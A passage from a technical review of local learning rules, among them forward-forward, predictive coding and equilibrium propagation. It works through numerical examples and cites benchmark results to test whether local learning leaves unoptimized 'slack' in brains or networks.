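A local rule can also fail because it omits one of the routes by which a weight affects the result. *Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks* (Diaz and Hesse, 2026) studies synapses that temporarily strengthen or weaken after transmitting spikes, which gives the network a short memory. A neuron's incoming weights affect when it fires, which changes the state of its outgoing synapses and therefore what they transmit later. E-prop, a standard local rule, omits this route, so a network trained with it can learn to read the memory but not to write to it. On a task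 that required writing, e-prop stayed at chance, as did backpropagation through time when the researchers removed the same route from its gradient. When they added the route to e-prop, using a second eligibility trace at each synapse and random feedback, accuracy rose to 0.95, compared with 0.96 for full backpropagation through time.

These results suggest that orthonormal's second premise does not follow directly from the first. Feedback alignment and the extended e-prop use only signals available at the synapse, but both can use a single error to make a useful correction to a connection far from the output.

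### Forward-forward

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on different data. *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (2023) describes the original setup, in which a positive example is an image combined with its correct label and a negative example is an image combined with a wrong one. Each layer learns to make its "goodness", usually the sum of its squared activities, high for positive examples and low for negative ones. To classify a new image, one can run it with each possible label and choose the label that produces the most goodness.

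Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss of a single layer as

−log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻)

where G⁺ and G⁻ are the layer's goodness for a positive and a negative example, θ is a threshold, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is low when G⁺ is well above the threshold and G⁻ well below it. Each layer follows the gradient of its own loss, and no gradient passes between layers. The activities are also rescaled on the way to the next layer, because otherwise that layer could simply reuse the goodness it received.

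In the chain of three weights from the first section, the input of 1 can serve as a positive example, with the threshold set to 4. The first hidden neuron has activity 2, so its goodness is 4 and σ(4 − 4) is 0.5. The gradient for w1 is −(1 − 0.5) × 2 × 2 × 1 = −2, and a step of 0.1 raises w1 from 2 to 2.2. If w3 flips from 1 to −1, this calculation stays the same, and w1 still rises to 2.2. Under backpropagation, the same flip changed the gradient for w1 from −0.5 to +1.5, so w1 had to go down.

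As with any local objective, later layers can adapt to the output of w1, but w1 gets no training signal to make that output more useful to them. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) notes that forward-forward in effect fits a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than one deep network.

### Two explanations for the gap

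Forward-forward networks are usually less accurate than networks trained with backpropagation, and Wu, Liu and Chen offer two reasons.

One problem with forward-forward training is that each layer's input keeps changing as it learns. All the layers update at once, so by the time the second layer has adjusted to the first, the first has changed. Backpropagation also updates all the layers at once, but it does so to reduce a single shared loss. Forward-forward layers have separate losses, so a change that lowers one layer's loss can raise the next layer's. The paper proves that the average distance between the layers' losses and the lowest values they could reach shrinks quickly at first, down to an error floor.

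But the proof gives only an upper limit on that floor, so the true floor could in principle be zero. The proof also applies only while the weights stay near their random starting values, which is most plausible in very wide networks and early in training. The experimental support comes from toy networks with 2 to 16 layers, whose losses fell fast for about 1,000 steps and then levelled off at a value that depended on depth.

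The other explanation is that deep layers come to represent all inputs in much the same way. If the similarity between a layer's activity patterns is close to 1 for every pair of inputs, later layers have almost no information left to distinguish them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, similarity approaches 1 exponentially as depth increases. Backpropagation, by contrast, can send different corrections for two inputs that a layer represents similarly but that need different answers.

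The theorem assumes that each layer's weights are independent random draws from the same distribution, which describes trained layers poorly. It also assumes that the representations are already nearly identical and that each further layer tends to shrink the remaining differences. So it explains how a collapse would proceed once it had begun, but it doesn't prove that forward-forward training causes one. The matching theorem for backpropagation assumes that error signals travel back in nearly the same way for every input, and the authors tested this only in untrained networks with random inputs.

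The experiments are more convincing than the theory. In one, the researchers divided a 12-layer image network into blocks and let gradients pass only within each block. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the effective rank of the error signals, roughly the number of independent directions in which those signals push a layer.

| Training | Accuracy | Average effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0% | 2.2 |
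| 6 blocks of 2 layers | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 blocks of 3 layers | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 blocks of 4 layers | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 blocks of 6 layers | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 block of 12 layers | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Standard backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Removing the barriers recovers about 26 of the 33 points between strictly local training and backpropagation. The other 7 points must have another cause, because gradients already flow through all 12 layers in the single block. The most likely cause is the goodness objective itself. In a separate test on a smaller network, the researchers spread each weight update evenly over all its directions without changing its overall size. Forward-forward improved from 47.4% to 57.7%, but backpropagation was still 21 points ahead, so lack of variety in the updates explains some of the gap but not most of it.

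The gap is widest in language modelling. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with 7 million to 124 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. As the models grew, perplexity fell from 138 to 28 with backpropagation and from 516 to 258 with forward-forward, which did not improve with the last doubling in size. Training each layer separately to predict the next word worked much better, with perplexity falling from 166 to 42, but this method also fell further behind backpropagation as the models grew, from 1.2 times its perplexity to 1.5 times.

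### Results on real images

Hinton's original version of forward-forward scored about 59% on CIFAR-10, and later versions do far better. Chen built a stronger one to find out how much of the gap with backpropagation was due to weak earlier attempts. It scored 91.3% on CIFAR-10, while a closely matched network trained with backpropagation scored 93.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it scored 67.3% and the backpropagation network scored 73.2%.

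Chen found the opposite trend on artificial tasks, in which a small random network supplied the correct labels. Forward-forward went from slightly behind with 5 classes to 2 points ahead with 50. Chen thinks the trends differ because extra classes in the artificial tasks only add outputs, while extra classes of photographs also require finer distinctions. CIFAR-100 allows a partial check because each image has both one of 100 narrow labels and one of 20 broad ones. The gap was 11.4 points with the narrow labels and 8.0 with the broad ones, though training had not levelled off in either case.

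Chen's method did worse on larger photographs, reaching 49.4% on ImageNet-100, a set of full-size photographs in a hundred classes. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, reached 73.0% with a deeper network and a better measure of goodness. Earlier measures added up the squared activity of each feature separately, while theirs also includes how features vary together. Backpropagation scored 87.6% on the same kind of network. The local method reached 84.0% when gradients could pass within blocks of four layers, which is consistent with the block experiment by Wu, Liu and Chen.

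Jiang and colleagues' local rule even scored slightly higher than backpropagation on CIFAR-100, 70.8% to 70.2%. But Chen's backpropagation network, which had a similar design but a different training recipe, scored 73.2%, so the local rule may have matched backpropagation mainly because the baseline was weak.

### When a local update equals the global one

Under some conditions, training each layer on its own objective loses nothing compared with backpropagation. In *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?*, Wu, Delrocq and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn, without labels, to tell whether two distorted images come from the same photograph. A network can learn this with one loss at the top and backpropagation, or with a copy of the loss at every layer and no gradient between layers.

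The team proved that both methods give exactly the same weight changes if the network is linear and every layer only rotates or reflects its input. Such a layer preserves all lengths and angles, so a loss that depends only on lengths and angles has the same value at every depth. In the chain, every weight would be 1 or −1. The squared activity of the first hidden neuron would then equal the squared activity of the output, and a change to w1 would affect both equally. Flipping the sign of w3 would make no difference, because squaring removes the sign. If a method has trainable connections for comparing activities within a layer, the proof also requires these connections to have their optimal values.

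In a simulated six-layer network that met the conditions, the local and global updates pointed in exactly the same direction. Dropping the conditions one at a time made the updates diverge, most in the early layers. The theorem doesn't cover forward-forward with its usual rescaling between layers.

Local training matches global training perfectly when a network only rotates its input, because such a network gains nothing from depth. Its first layer can produce any result that its last layer can.

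The theorem was more useful as a guide to better rules for ordinary networks. The researchers gave different parts of the image their own comparison connections and sent the top layer's activity directly to every layer below. Each weight changes according to a Hebbian product, a broadcast signal of −1, 0 or 1, and a prediction specific to the receiving neuron. This three-factor rule has the neuron-specific signal that a plain reward lacks. Their best version scored 81.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.5% for the same loss trained with backpropagation. On two harder sets of images, it scored 79.6% against backpropagation's 80.4%, and 37.8% against 37.6%. The team acknowledges that backpropagation would do better with a more modern network. Still, under equal conditions there was hardly any difference in accuracy for slack to explain.

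### Repetitive layers or rich hidden structure?

In orthonormal's account, a brain is full of elaborate patterns that survive because corrections don't reach them. Forward-forward networks mostly have a simpler problem, which is that their layers duplicate one another. When Chen compared the answers given by individual layers of a trained network, the last three were nearly redundant, differing from one another on only 3 to 6% of images. *FFR* (2026) found the same redundancy in networks that predict numbers instead of classes. When every layer predicted the target directly, all of them learned in almost the same way and became copies of one predictor. Giving the early layers a coarser version of the task and leaving the refinement to later ones avoided this. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) cites work on more complex networks in which the initial layers were unnecessary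 for accurate predictions or even harmful to them.

This slack is harmful, because similar layers perform better when trained with backpropagation. But it comes from useful structure never developing, rather than from training failing to remove unusual structure.

Some studies find richer organization. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes earlier work in which few neurons were active at a time, individual neurons were highly specialized and the classes formed clearly separate clusters. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) reports that image networks learned meaningful features that complement one another. Chen's first layer also disagreed with the deeper ones on more than half of the images, so the repetition is concentrated among the deeper layers. None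 of this organization looks like a leftover, though, because each layer's own loss rewards separating the classes, and specialized neurons do that well.

Accuracy figures could easily miss the kind of pattern orthonormal has in mind. A bad habit that causes one error in 10,000 images lowers a network's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and none of these experiments tested for such habits.

Of all these rules, Hebbian learning comes closest to producing rich structure that outcomes never shape. A neuron that follows Oja's rule learns to represent whatever varies most in its input. If that is brightness, the neuron will keep representing brightness no matter how often the task requires something else. In a person, patterns learned this way would reflect common features of their surroundings, so people with similar surroundings would tend to share them. A superstition that is peculiar to one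 person and does harm once a decade would need another explanation.

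## Predictive coding and how far its errors travel

In the row of neurons that illustrated orthonormal's argument, an error moved one neuron further inward each time it occurred. Predictive coding is a local learning method that avoids this limit, because its neurons exchange signals many times before any weight changes.

Predictive coding began as a theory of the cortex in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, nearer the senses, and any error travels up to the layer that made the prediction. Machine learning researchers usually reverse the network, so that each layer predicts the next one toward the output, and the correct answer replaces the sensory data. Errors still travel toward the layer that made the prediction, which in this version means backward from the output.

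### One error in the chain

A prediction here is just a calculation, the activity of one layer multiplied by the weights leading to the next. Every neuron has an error unit that holds the difference between its actual and predicted activity. The energy is half the sum of the squares of these errors. One round of learning has four stages:

1. The input passes forward and every neuron takes on its predicted activity, so all the errors are zero.
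2. The trainer fixes the output at the target, which creates an error there.
3. The network settles. Each hidden neuron repeatedly adjusts its activity by a small step size times a difference: the next neuron's error multiplied by the connecting weight, minus the neuron's own error. These adjustments lower the energy.
4. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its receiving neuron times the activity of its sending neuron.

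In the chain of three weights (2, 0.5 and 1), the forward pass gives the hidden neurons activities of 2 and 1, and the output is 1 when it should be 2. Errors here are actual minus predicted activity, the opposite sign to the error signals in the first section, so backpropagation's values are 1, 1 and 0.5 from the output backward. With a settling step of 0.1, the second hidden neuron first moves by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. This creates an error at that neuron, which then moves the first hidden neuron by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005.

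| Settling steps | Error at the output | Error at the second hidden neuron | Error at the first hidden neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.178 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.662 | 0.320 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.471 | 0.442 | 0.175 |
| Fully settled | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In predictive coding, a hidden neuron's activity stops changing when its error equals the next neuron's error times the weight connecting them. Backpropagation uses the same formula to pass errors back, so the errors settle in the same proportions as backpropagation's.

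The correction to w1 also has the right sign. If w3 flips to −1, the output error starts at 3 and the error at the first hidden neuron settles at −0.667, so w1 goes down. The first signal to reach that neuron is only −0.015, but it already has the correct sign, which a broadcast reward can't guarantee.

The rule uses only local signals, but how far an error travels depends on how long the network settles. After one settling step, w1 gets no correction. After two, it gets 1% of the correction backpropagation would give it, and after twenty, about 35%. If the activity has time to settle, a single error is enough to correct the connection furthest from it, which contradicts orthonormal's second premise.

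*A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh, 2026) states the general result that once a predictive coding network has settled, each layer's error depends only on the output error and the connections between that layer and the output. The paper also studies networks in which the output error goes straight to every hidden layer. In linear networks with two hidden layers, like the chain, both designs reached the same final state by different paths. With eight layers, the final states differed slightly.

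### When predictive coding equals backpropagation

Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, showed that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation in ordinary layered networks. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, extended this to any differentiable calculation without loops. They tested it on a formula that combined a tangent, a square root and a sine, and the errors quickly settled to match the exact gradients. They also built predictive coding versions of standard networks for images and sequences, which performed as well as those trained with backpropagation.

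Predictive coding matches backpropagation exactly only under certain conditions. In the fully settled chain, w1, w2 and w3 change in proportion to 0.222, 0.988 and 0.691, whereas backpropagation gives 0.5, 2 and 1. The results differ partly because the hidden neurons have moved toward values that suit the target and absorbed part of the error. Their new activities, 2.22 and 1.56 instead of 2 and 1, are also used to calculate the weight changes.

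The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) describes the usual condition, the fixed prediction assumption, under which every prediction stays fixed at its value from the forward pass while the network settles. In the chain, the output error then stays at 1, the hidden errors settle at exactly 1 and 0.5, and the weight changes match backpropagation's if they also use the forward activities. However, the network must then store values from the forward pass, as backpropagation does.

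The review also reports that the first update can equal backpropagation's without frozen predictions. In the chain, the two match if the settling step is 1 and each weight changes as soon as the error reaches it, because the error then arrives at full strength, first as 1 and then as 0.5. The timing has to be exact. If the network kept updating its activity with any step above about 0.89, the activity would overshoot further each time and never settle.

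A third route is to make the network very wide. In the chain, settling divides the output error by 1 + w3² + (w2 × w3)², which is 2.25. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) proved that with their weight scaling, the corresponding divisor approaches 1 when the layers are much wider than the network is deep. Predictive coding then computes the same gradients as backpropagation. The proof covers linear networks with shortcuts that carry each layer's input past it. The gradients matched closely at the start of training when the width was about 32 times the depth, but in large networks they stopped matching as training went on.

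When these conditions fail, predictive coding is a different learning rule from backpropagation, though not necessarily a worse one. In a 20-layer linear network, Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2026) found in *ePC* that the weight changes computed after it had fully settled differed from backpropagation's in direction and size at every layer. In the chain, all three weights still move in the right direction.

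Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the 2020 proof, later argued that gradient descent leaves no slack. His argument would apply equally to a local rule that computes the same numbers, so locality alone can't explain why a brain would keep harmful patterns.

Predictive coding does not solve the weight transport problem, though, because the errors still travel back through copies of the forward weights.

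### Why early layers can go untrained

Predictive coding has worked poorly in deep networks, and Goemaere and colleagues traced much of the problem to incomplete settling. They compared standard predictive coding with backpropagation and with their own error-based version, which reaches the same settled state faster by a non-local method. The table gives each method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss.

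| Layers | Standard predictive coding | Error-based predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.7% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| 7 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 76.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| 18 | 53.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

The 18-layer network was unstable in the team's own runs with standard predictive coding, so that figure comes from an earlier benchmark.

Errors are slow to reach distant layers because the first signal to reach a neuron is multiplied by the settling step size at every layer along the way. With a step size of 0.1, it shrinks tenfold per layer, apart from the effect of the weights. With typical step sizes of 0.01 to 0.1, within 4 to 8 steps it becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register. It then stalls until enough has built up to move the next layer. In the 20-layer linear network, the signal took nearly 100 steps to get from the output to the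 layer nearest the input. Deep nonlinear networks needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly. By comparison, researchers typically allow about five steps per layer, according to *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026).

Stopping early can leave the layers near the input completely untrained. Researchers often judge that a network has settled when its activity changes little, but this check would miss the problem because activity also stays still in a layer that the error has not yet reached.

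The problem is worst for small errors. In a trained network that already handled an example well, the error signal needed almost 1,000 steps to move back one layer. Goemaere and colleagues suggest that only difficult or mislabelled examples may produce errors large enough to train the early layers. This is close to orthonormal's claim that unremarkable errors never reach the patterns far upstream, except that here the error's size matters rather than its rarity. A single large error could therefore reach the early layers where a small, repeated one might never do so.

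### Getting the error to every layer

Innocenti and colleagues trained networks of up to 128 layers, with shortcuts around the layers, using a method they call μPC. It scales the weights so that activity neither shrinks toward zero nor grows out of control as it passes forward through the layers. The networks reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits within 5 passes through the data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, in fewer than 15.

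The 128-layer network settled for only as many steps as it had hidden layers, so Goemaere and colleagues reproduced it and ran one training step to check how far the error travelled. More than 80 layers got no usable signal. The network still worked because these untrained layers passed the input along almost unchanged, leaving the 40 or so trained layers to do the task. The untrained layers are slack, but they are closer to simple pass-throughs than to the elaborate leftover habits in orthonormal's account. Whether the slack is harmful depends on whether training those layers would have lowered the loss, and simple images are a poor test of that.

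**Computing the settled state directly.** The error-based version adjusts the errors themselves, and works out how each one affects the output by sending signals through the whole network at once. In the 20-layer linear network, it settled more than 100 times faster than the standard version. It isn't local, so it isn't a model of a brain, but it can show what a local network would learn if it had enough time. The accuracy figures in the table may be weak evidence of what fully settled predictive coding learns, because the settings that worked best were close to those at which the method becomes ordinary backpropagation.

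**Adding direct connections from the output.** Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, gave hidden layers their own connections from the output error. These have fixed random weights, as in feedback alignment, but they nudge the activity at every settling step instead of changing the weights directly. The researchers left out forward shortcuts, so the input had to pass through every layer and untrained layers would do real damage. Accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives about 10%, was as follows:

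| Layers | Standard predictive coding | With error highways | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| 16 | 35.5% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| 32 | 13.4% | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| 128 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

Weakening the highways in a 64-layer network brought its accuracy back to near chance, which is good evidence that they caused the improvement. A 32-layer network reached 93.1% accuracy with a highway to only every fourth layer. With one to every tenth layer, accuracy fell to 84.0% and varied widely between runs.

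All three methods did best with four layers, so the task doesn't need depth. The experiment shows that a mostly layer-by-layer method can train 128 layers, but not that it can use them to improve accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the 128-layer network with highways scored 82.1%, compared with 85.6% for backpropagation.

Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment*, also connected the output to every hidden layer, but their feedback weights are learned. The feedback makes a preliminary change to the forward weights, which creates an error at every layer before settling begins. With this change, a single settling step matched or beat standard predictive coding. In networks of 7 and 9 layers, training time fell by more than 60%. Mohammadi and Ororbia object that the feedback adjusts each layer directly only once, after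 which any further guidance must travel back layer by layer.

Both methods expose an ambiguity in orthonormal's first premise, that a neuron learns only from signals about one step away. Any layer directly connected to the output is one step away from it, so the premise could be true even of a brain in which no pattern is far from the errors it causes.

### Does the decay belong to the simulation or to the method?

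The decay comes from the method, but it is temporary, and it does lasting harm only when settling stops too soon. Goemaere and colleagues argue that computers make this likely because every settling step costs computing time. A physical circuit would settle continuously, at little cost. Their simplified model of such a circuit gives the strength of the signal i layers back from the output as

tⁱ × e⁻ᵗ / i!

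where t is the time since the error appeared, in units of how quickly a neuron responds. Ten layers back, the signal is about one ten-millionth of the original error when t = 1, but about an eighth of it when t = 10. In this model, the time an error needs grows roughly in line with the number of layers.

The model leaves out the effects of the weights and of signals travelling forward again. Innocenti and colleagues found that these effects matter. As networks get wider, deeper or better trained, some combinations of activity settle far more slowly than others. They suggest that this would happen on any hardware. μPC doesn't fix the slow settling. Goemaere and colleagues conclude that a brain would not suffer from the decay, though they mention noise as a possible problem. Their conclusion holds only if neurons have time to settle before the next thing happens, and experiments would have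 to test whether cortical neurons do.

More settling can't restore an error signal that the weights shrink. In the chain, the error halves between the second hidden neuron and the first because w2 is 0.5. Twenty such weights in a row would shrink it about a millionfold, just as they would in backpropagation.

### Moving the activity before the weights

Song, Millidge and colleagues, in *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity*, think that matching backpropagation is the wrong goal. They point out that earlier demonstrations of equivalence made the teaching signal extremely weak or brief, which kept the activity almost still before the weights changed. If the activity can move freely, it first shifts to where it should be after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely next time. They call this prospective configuration. In the chain, the hidden neurons move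 from 2 and 1 to 2.22 and 1.56 before any weight changes.

In one example, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led to the wrong prediction. Some of those connections also led the bear to expect the smell, so it now expects that less too. When new learning damages existing knowledge in this way, it is called interference.

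Suppose one input of 1 feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds a sound output and a smell output, and all three weights are 1. Both outputs are 1, but the sound should be 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation lowers the input weight and the sound weight to 0.9. On the next pass, the sound output is 0.81, which is better, but the smell output has dropped to 0.9.

In predictive coding, the hidden neuron first settles at 0.667, between the values that would predict the sound and the smell correctly. This lower hidden activity predicts too little smell, so the smell output has a positive error of 0.333. The smell weight therefore rises while the other two fall. With a learning rate of 0.25, the sound output again drops to 0.81, but the smell output drops only to 0.97. The initially correct smell prediction thus falls about a third as much as under backpropagation, for the same improvement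 in the sound prediction.

To measure this effect, Song and colleagues compared the direction in which the outputs changed with the direction in which they should have changed. In randomly generated networks, agreement fell with depth under both rules but stayed much higher with predictive coding. They then trained a 15-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, with each rule at its own best learning rate, and predictive coding reduced the error faster. Its advantage was clearest in deep networks. They also report better results with predictive coding when examples arrive one at a time, when there are few of them, when the environment changes, and when a network learns several tasks in turn.

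If brains learn this way, they could preserve old patterns even when errors reach every connection. A commenter on orthonormal's post suggested that the brain restricts its updates to avoid damaging earlier learning. Prospective configuration would reduce that damage without blocking any updates, because the settled activity already reflects each correction's side effects.

Goemaere and colleagues are less sure that the benefits for learning one task after another will last. They want these experiments repeated in deeper networks that have properly settled, since the benefits may come from errors failing to reach the early layers. If those layers hardly change, the network would forget less of what it learned on earlier tasks.

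## Equilibrium propagation and the recovery of the global gradient

Predictive coding usually fixes the output at the target. This shifts the activity of the whole network, which is one reason its weight changes differ from backpropagation's. Equilibrium propagation moves the output only slightly toward the target. As this push gets smaller, the weight changes approach the exact gradient, even though each one depends only on nearby activity. *Equilibrium Propagation* (Scellier and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for networks whose activity settles to a minimum of an energy function.

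### The two phases

Learning from one example takes three steps:

1. In the free phase, the trainer fixes the input and lets the network settle. The output it reaches is its answer.
2. In the nudged phase, the trainer adds β times the loss to the energy, where β is a small number that sets the strength of the nudge. This pulls the output slightly toward the target. The network settles again, and the disturbance spreads back from the output through the hidden neurons.
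3. Each weight changes by the difference in local activity between the two settled states, divided by β.

Scellier and Bengio used a version of the Hopfield network, a classic model in which every connection has the same strength in both directions. The local quantity there is the product of the activities of the two connected neurons:

change in w = rate × (product in the nudged state − product in the free state) / β

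The learning rule amounts to Hebb's rule in the nudged phase and its reverse in the free phase. A synapse wouldn't need to store the free state, because it could change gradually as the activity moves from the free state to the nudged one. Scellier and Bengio note that this gradual version resembles spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the change to a real synapse depends on the relative timing of spikes.

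### Why the difference equals the gradient

Correcting a weight requires knowing how much the neuron it feeds into affects the output. In the chain of three weights, a small force that raises the first hidden neuron by 0.01 raises the output by 0.005, because w2 × w3 is 0.5. If the chain settles to an energy minimum, applying the same force to the output instead raises the first hidden neuron by that same 0.005. The neuron's movement therefore shows how much it affects the output.

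In *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model*, Kendall (2026) uses this symmetry to explain the method. One disturbance at the output reaches every neuron and carries the right information to each, so the gradient estimate is much less noisy than one made by trying random variations.

The proof is short. Let F be the energy plus β times the loss, and let G be the value of F once the network has settled. At a settled state, tiny changes in activity leave F unchanged. So to find how G responds to a small change in β or in a weight, one can ignore the resulting shift in activity. This gives two facts:

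- When β changes, G changes at a rate equal to the loss.
- When a weight w changes, G changes at the rate ∂F/∂w, calculated with the activity held still. This rate depends only on signals at the connection.

For a smooth function, the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The rate at which the loss changes with w must therefore equal the rate at which the local quantity changes with β:

d(loss)/dw = d(∂F/∂w)/dβ, at β = 0

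The left side is the gradient. The two phases estimate the right side by measuring the local quantity with and without the nudge. The result holds for any architecture with a suitably smooth energy, provided the network has settled.

### The chain with a nudged output

With the predictive-coding energy, all errors are zero in the free phase, so the weight changes come only from the nudged phase. They equal the changes given by the usual predictive coding rule, divided by β.

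The free activities are 2, 1 and 1, and the target is 2. With β = 0.1, the output settles at about 1.18. The errors, from the output backward, are 0.082, 0.082 and 0.041, and the first hidden neuron's activity is now 2.04. The change to w2 is therefore 0.082 × 2.04 / 0.1, or about 1.67.

| Nudge strength | Shift of the first hidden neuron | Change to w1 | Change to w2 | Change to w3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
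| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.41 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.99 |
| Average of 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.041 and −0.065 | 0.53 | 2.08 | 0.99 |
| Backpropagation | none | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The method in the third row uses a second nudge, away from the target, which cancels much of the inaccuracy. Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, used it to train deep image networks.

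If w3 flips to −1, a nudge of 0.01 changes w1 by −1.47, close to the correct −1.5. The sign is right because the nudge now moves the first hidden neuron down instead of up.

A very strong nudge holds the output at the target, and the errors then approach those of fully settled predictive coding.

### Local signals without extra slack

If a brain learned this way, each synapse would use only signals from its own two neurons, as in orthonormal's first premise. But a single error would still lead to corrections in every connection that contributed to it, so the second premise would not hold. Millidge's argument about gradient descent would then apply to the brain too.

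In orthonormal's account, errors enter at the senses rather than at an output layer. Equilibrium propagation can accommodate this because, according to Kendall, the loss can depend on any group of neurons in the network, and its gradient can reach any other group. The nudge could therefore act on the neurons that predict input from the eyes and ears.

So local learning does not by itself imply that a mind will keep unoptimized patterns. Anyone who argues that brains keep harmful patterns because they learn locally would have to show that brains can't meet the conditions of the proof or come close enough to them.

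### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

In the largest test so far, *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (June 2026), Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a 10-layer image network on the full ImageNet benchmark of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They nudged the output in both directions with a strength of 0.05 and allowed ten settling steps for each nudge. The network's top-ranked label was correct for 66.2% of test images, compared with 67.7% for backpropagation. The correct label was among its top five for 86.8%, compared with 87.8%.

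The gap disappeared on smaller tasks. A five-layer network scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10, against 92.0% for backpropagation, and both methods scored 69.9% on CIFAR-100. The choice of loss and the starting weights mattered far more than the learning method.

The full ImageNet result comes close in accuracy, but not in computing power, to what Al Mubasher and Awad said would change their minds about local rules. Training took 18 days on one graphics processor, while backpropagation took 36 hours. Nudging in only one direction, chosen at random for each example, cut the time to 10 days but lowered accuracy by about a percentage point.

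The method also works for generating images. *PotentialEP* (Gower, October 2026) trained a generator on CIFAR-10. Its weight updates had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with backpropagation's, where 1 means the same direction. Its FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, was 3.64, compared with 3.54 for backpropagation (lower is better).

Progress to this point took a decade. The original networks had one to three hidden layers and misclassified 2 to 3% of handwritten digits. In 2022, Laborieux and Zenke reached 36.5% accuracy on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 37.2% for backpropagation (*Holomorphic Equilibrium Propagation Computes Exact Gradients Through Finite Size Oscillations*).

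### Settling time and symmetric connections

In the original experiments, the free phase took 20 steps with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three. Predictive coding networks avoid these steps because an ordinary forward pass gives the settled free state. Kerjan and colleagues found that the nudged phase still took about as many steps as the network had layers.

Their way of settling may not suit a physical system, though. They updated the even-numbered layers and then the odd-numbered ones, because updating all the layers together worked badly. The total energy often rose during the nudged phase. The proof still applies, since it requires only a state in which small changes in activity leave the energy unchanged. But a circuit that can only lower its energy might never reach that state.

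Weakening the feedback connections makes the network settle faster. Liu and Chen (2025), in *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation*, reduced feedback to a hundredth of its usual strength in a network with three hidden layers. The free phase then took 18 steps instead of the 180 in earlier work, and training took about one hour instead of more than eight. Accuracy on handwritten digits was almost the same, at 97.8% compared with 98.0%. In deeper networks, very weak feedback lowered accuracy, probably because too little of the error reached the early layers, but shortcuts between distant layers helped. A brain might face the same trade-off between settling quickly and correcting distant connections.

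A harder requirement is that the input stay still while the network settles. Scellier and Bengio acknowledge that the brain's input keeps changing and that their method doesn't cover this. The input might stay still long enough during a glance at a still picture, but probably not during a conversation or while watching a moving animal, unless the brain could somehow hold a recent event steady.

Symmetric connections are probably easier to do without. If the connections are not symmetric, the proof no longer guarantees the exact gradient, but work on random feedback and local alignment rules suggests that a network can still learn.

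Real neurons are also more complicated than ones that settle to an energy minimum. Kendall applied the method to FitzHugh–Nagumo neurons, a very simple model that can produce spikes. One part of each neuron pushes the energy up while another pushes it down. The symmetry the method needs still holds once the network reaches a steady state, and a trained network misread 2.8% of handwritten digits. But the connections were still symmetric, and the proof doesn't cover a network whose activity keeps changing.

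### Would noise hide small corrections?

A small nudge gives an accurate gradient but a weak signal. In the chain, a nudge of 0.01 moves the first hidden neuron by only 0.0049. Suppose that neuron's error fluctuates at random with a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing by the nudge strength β multiplies the signal and the noise by 100, so the correction to w1 is 0.49 with noise of 1. With a nudge of 0.1, the correction is less accurate, at 0.41, but much more reliable, because the noise is only 0.1.

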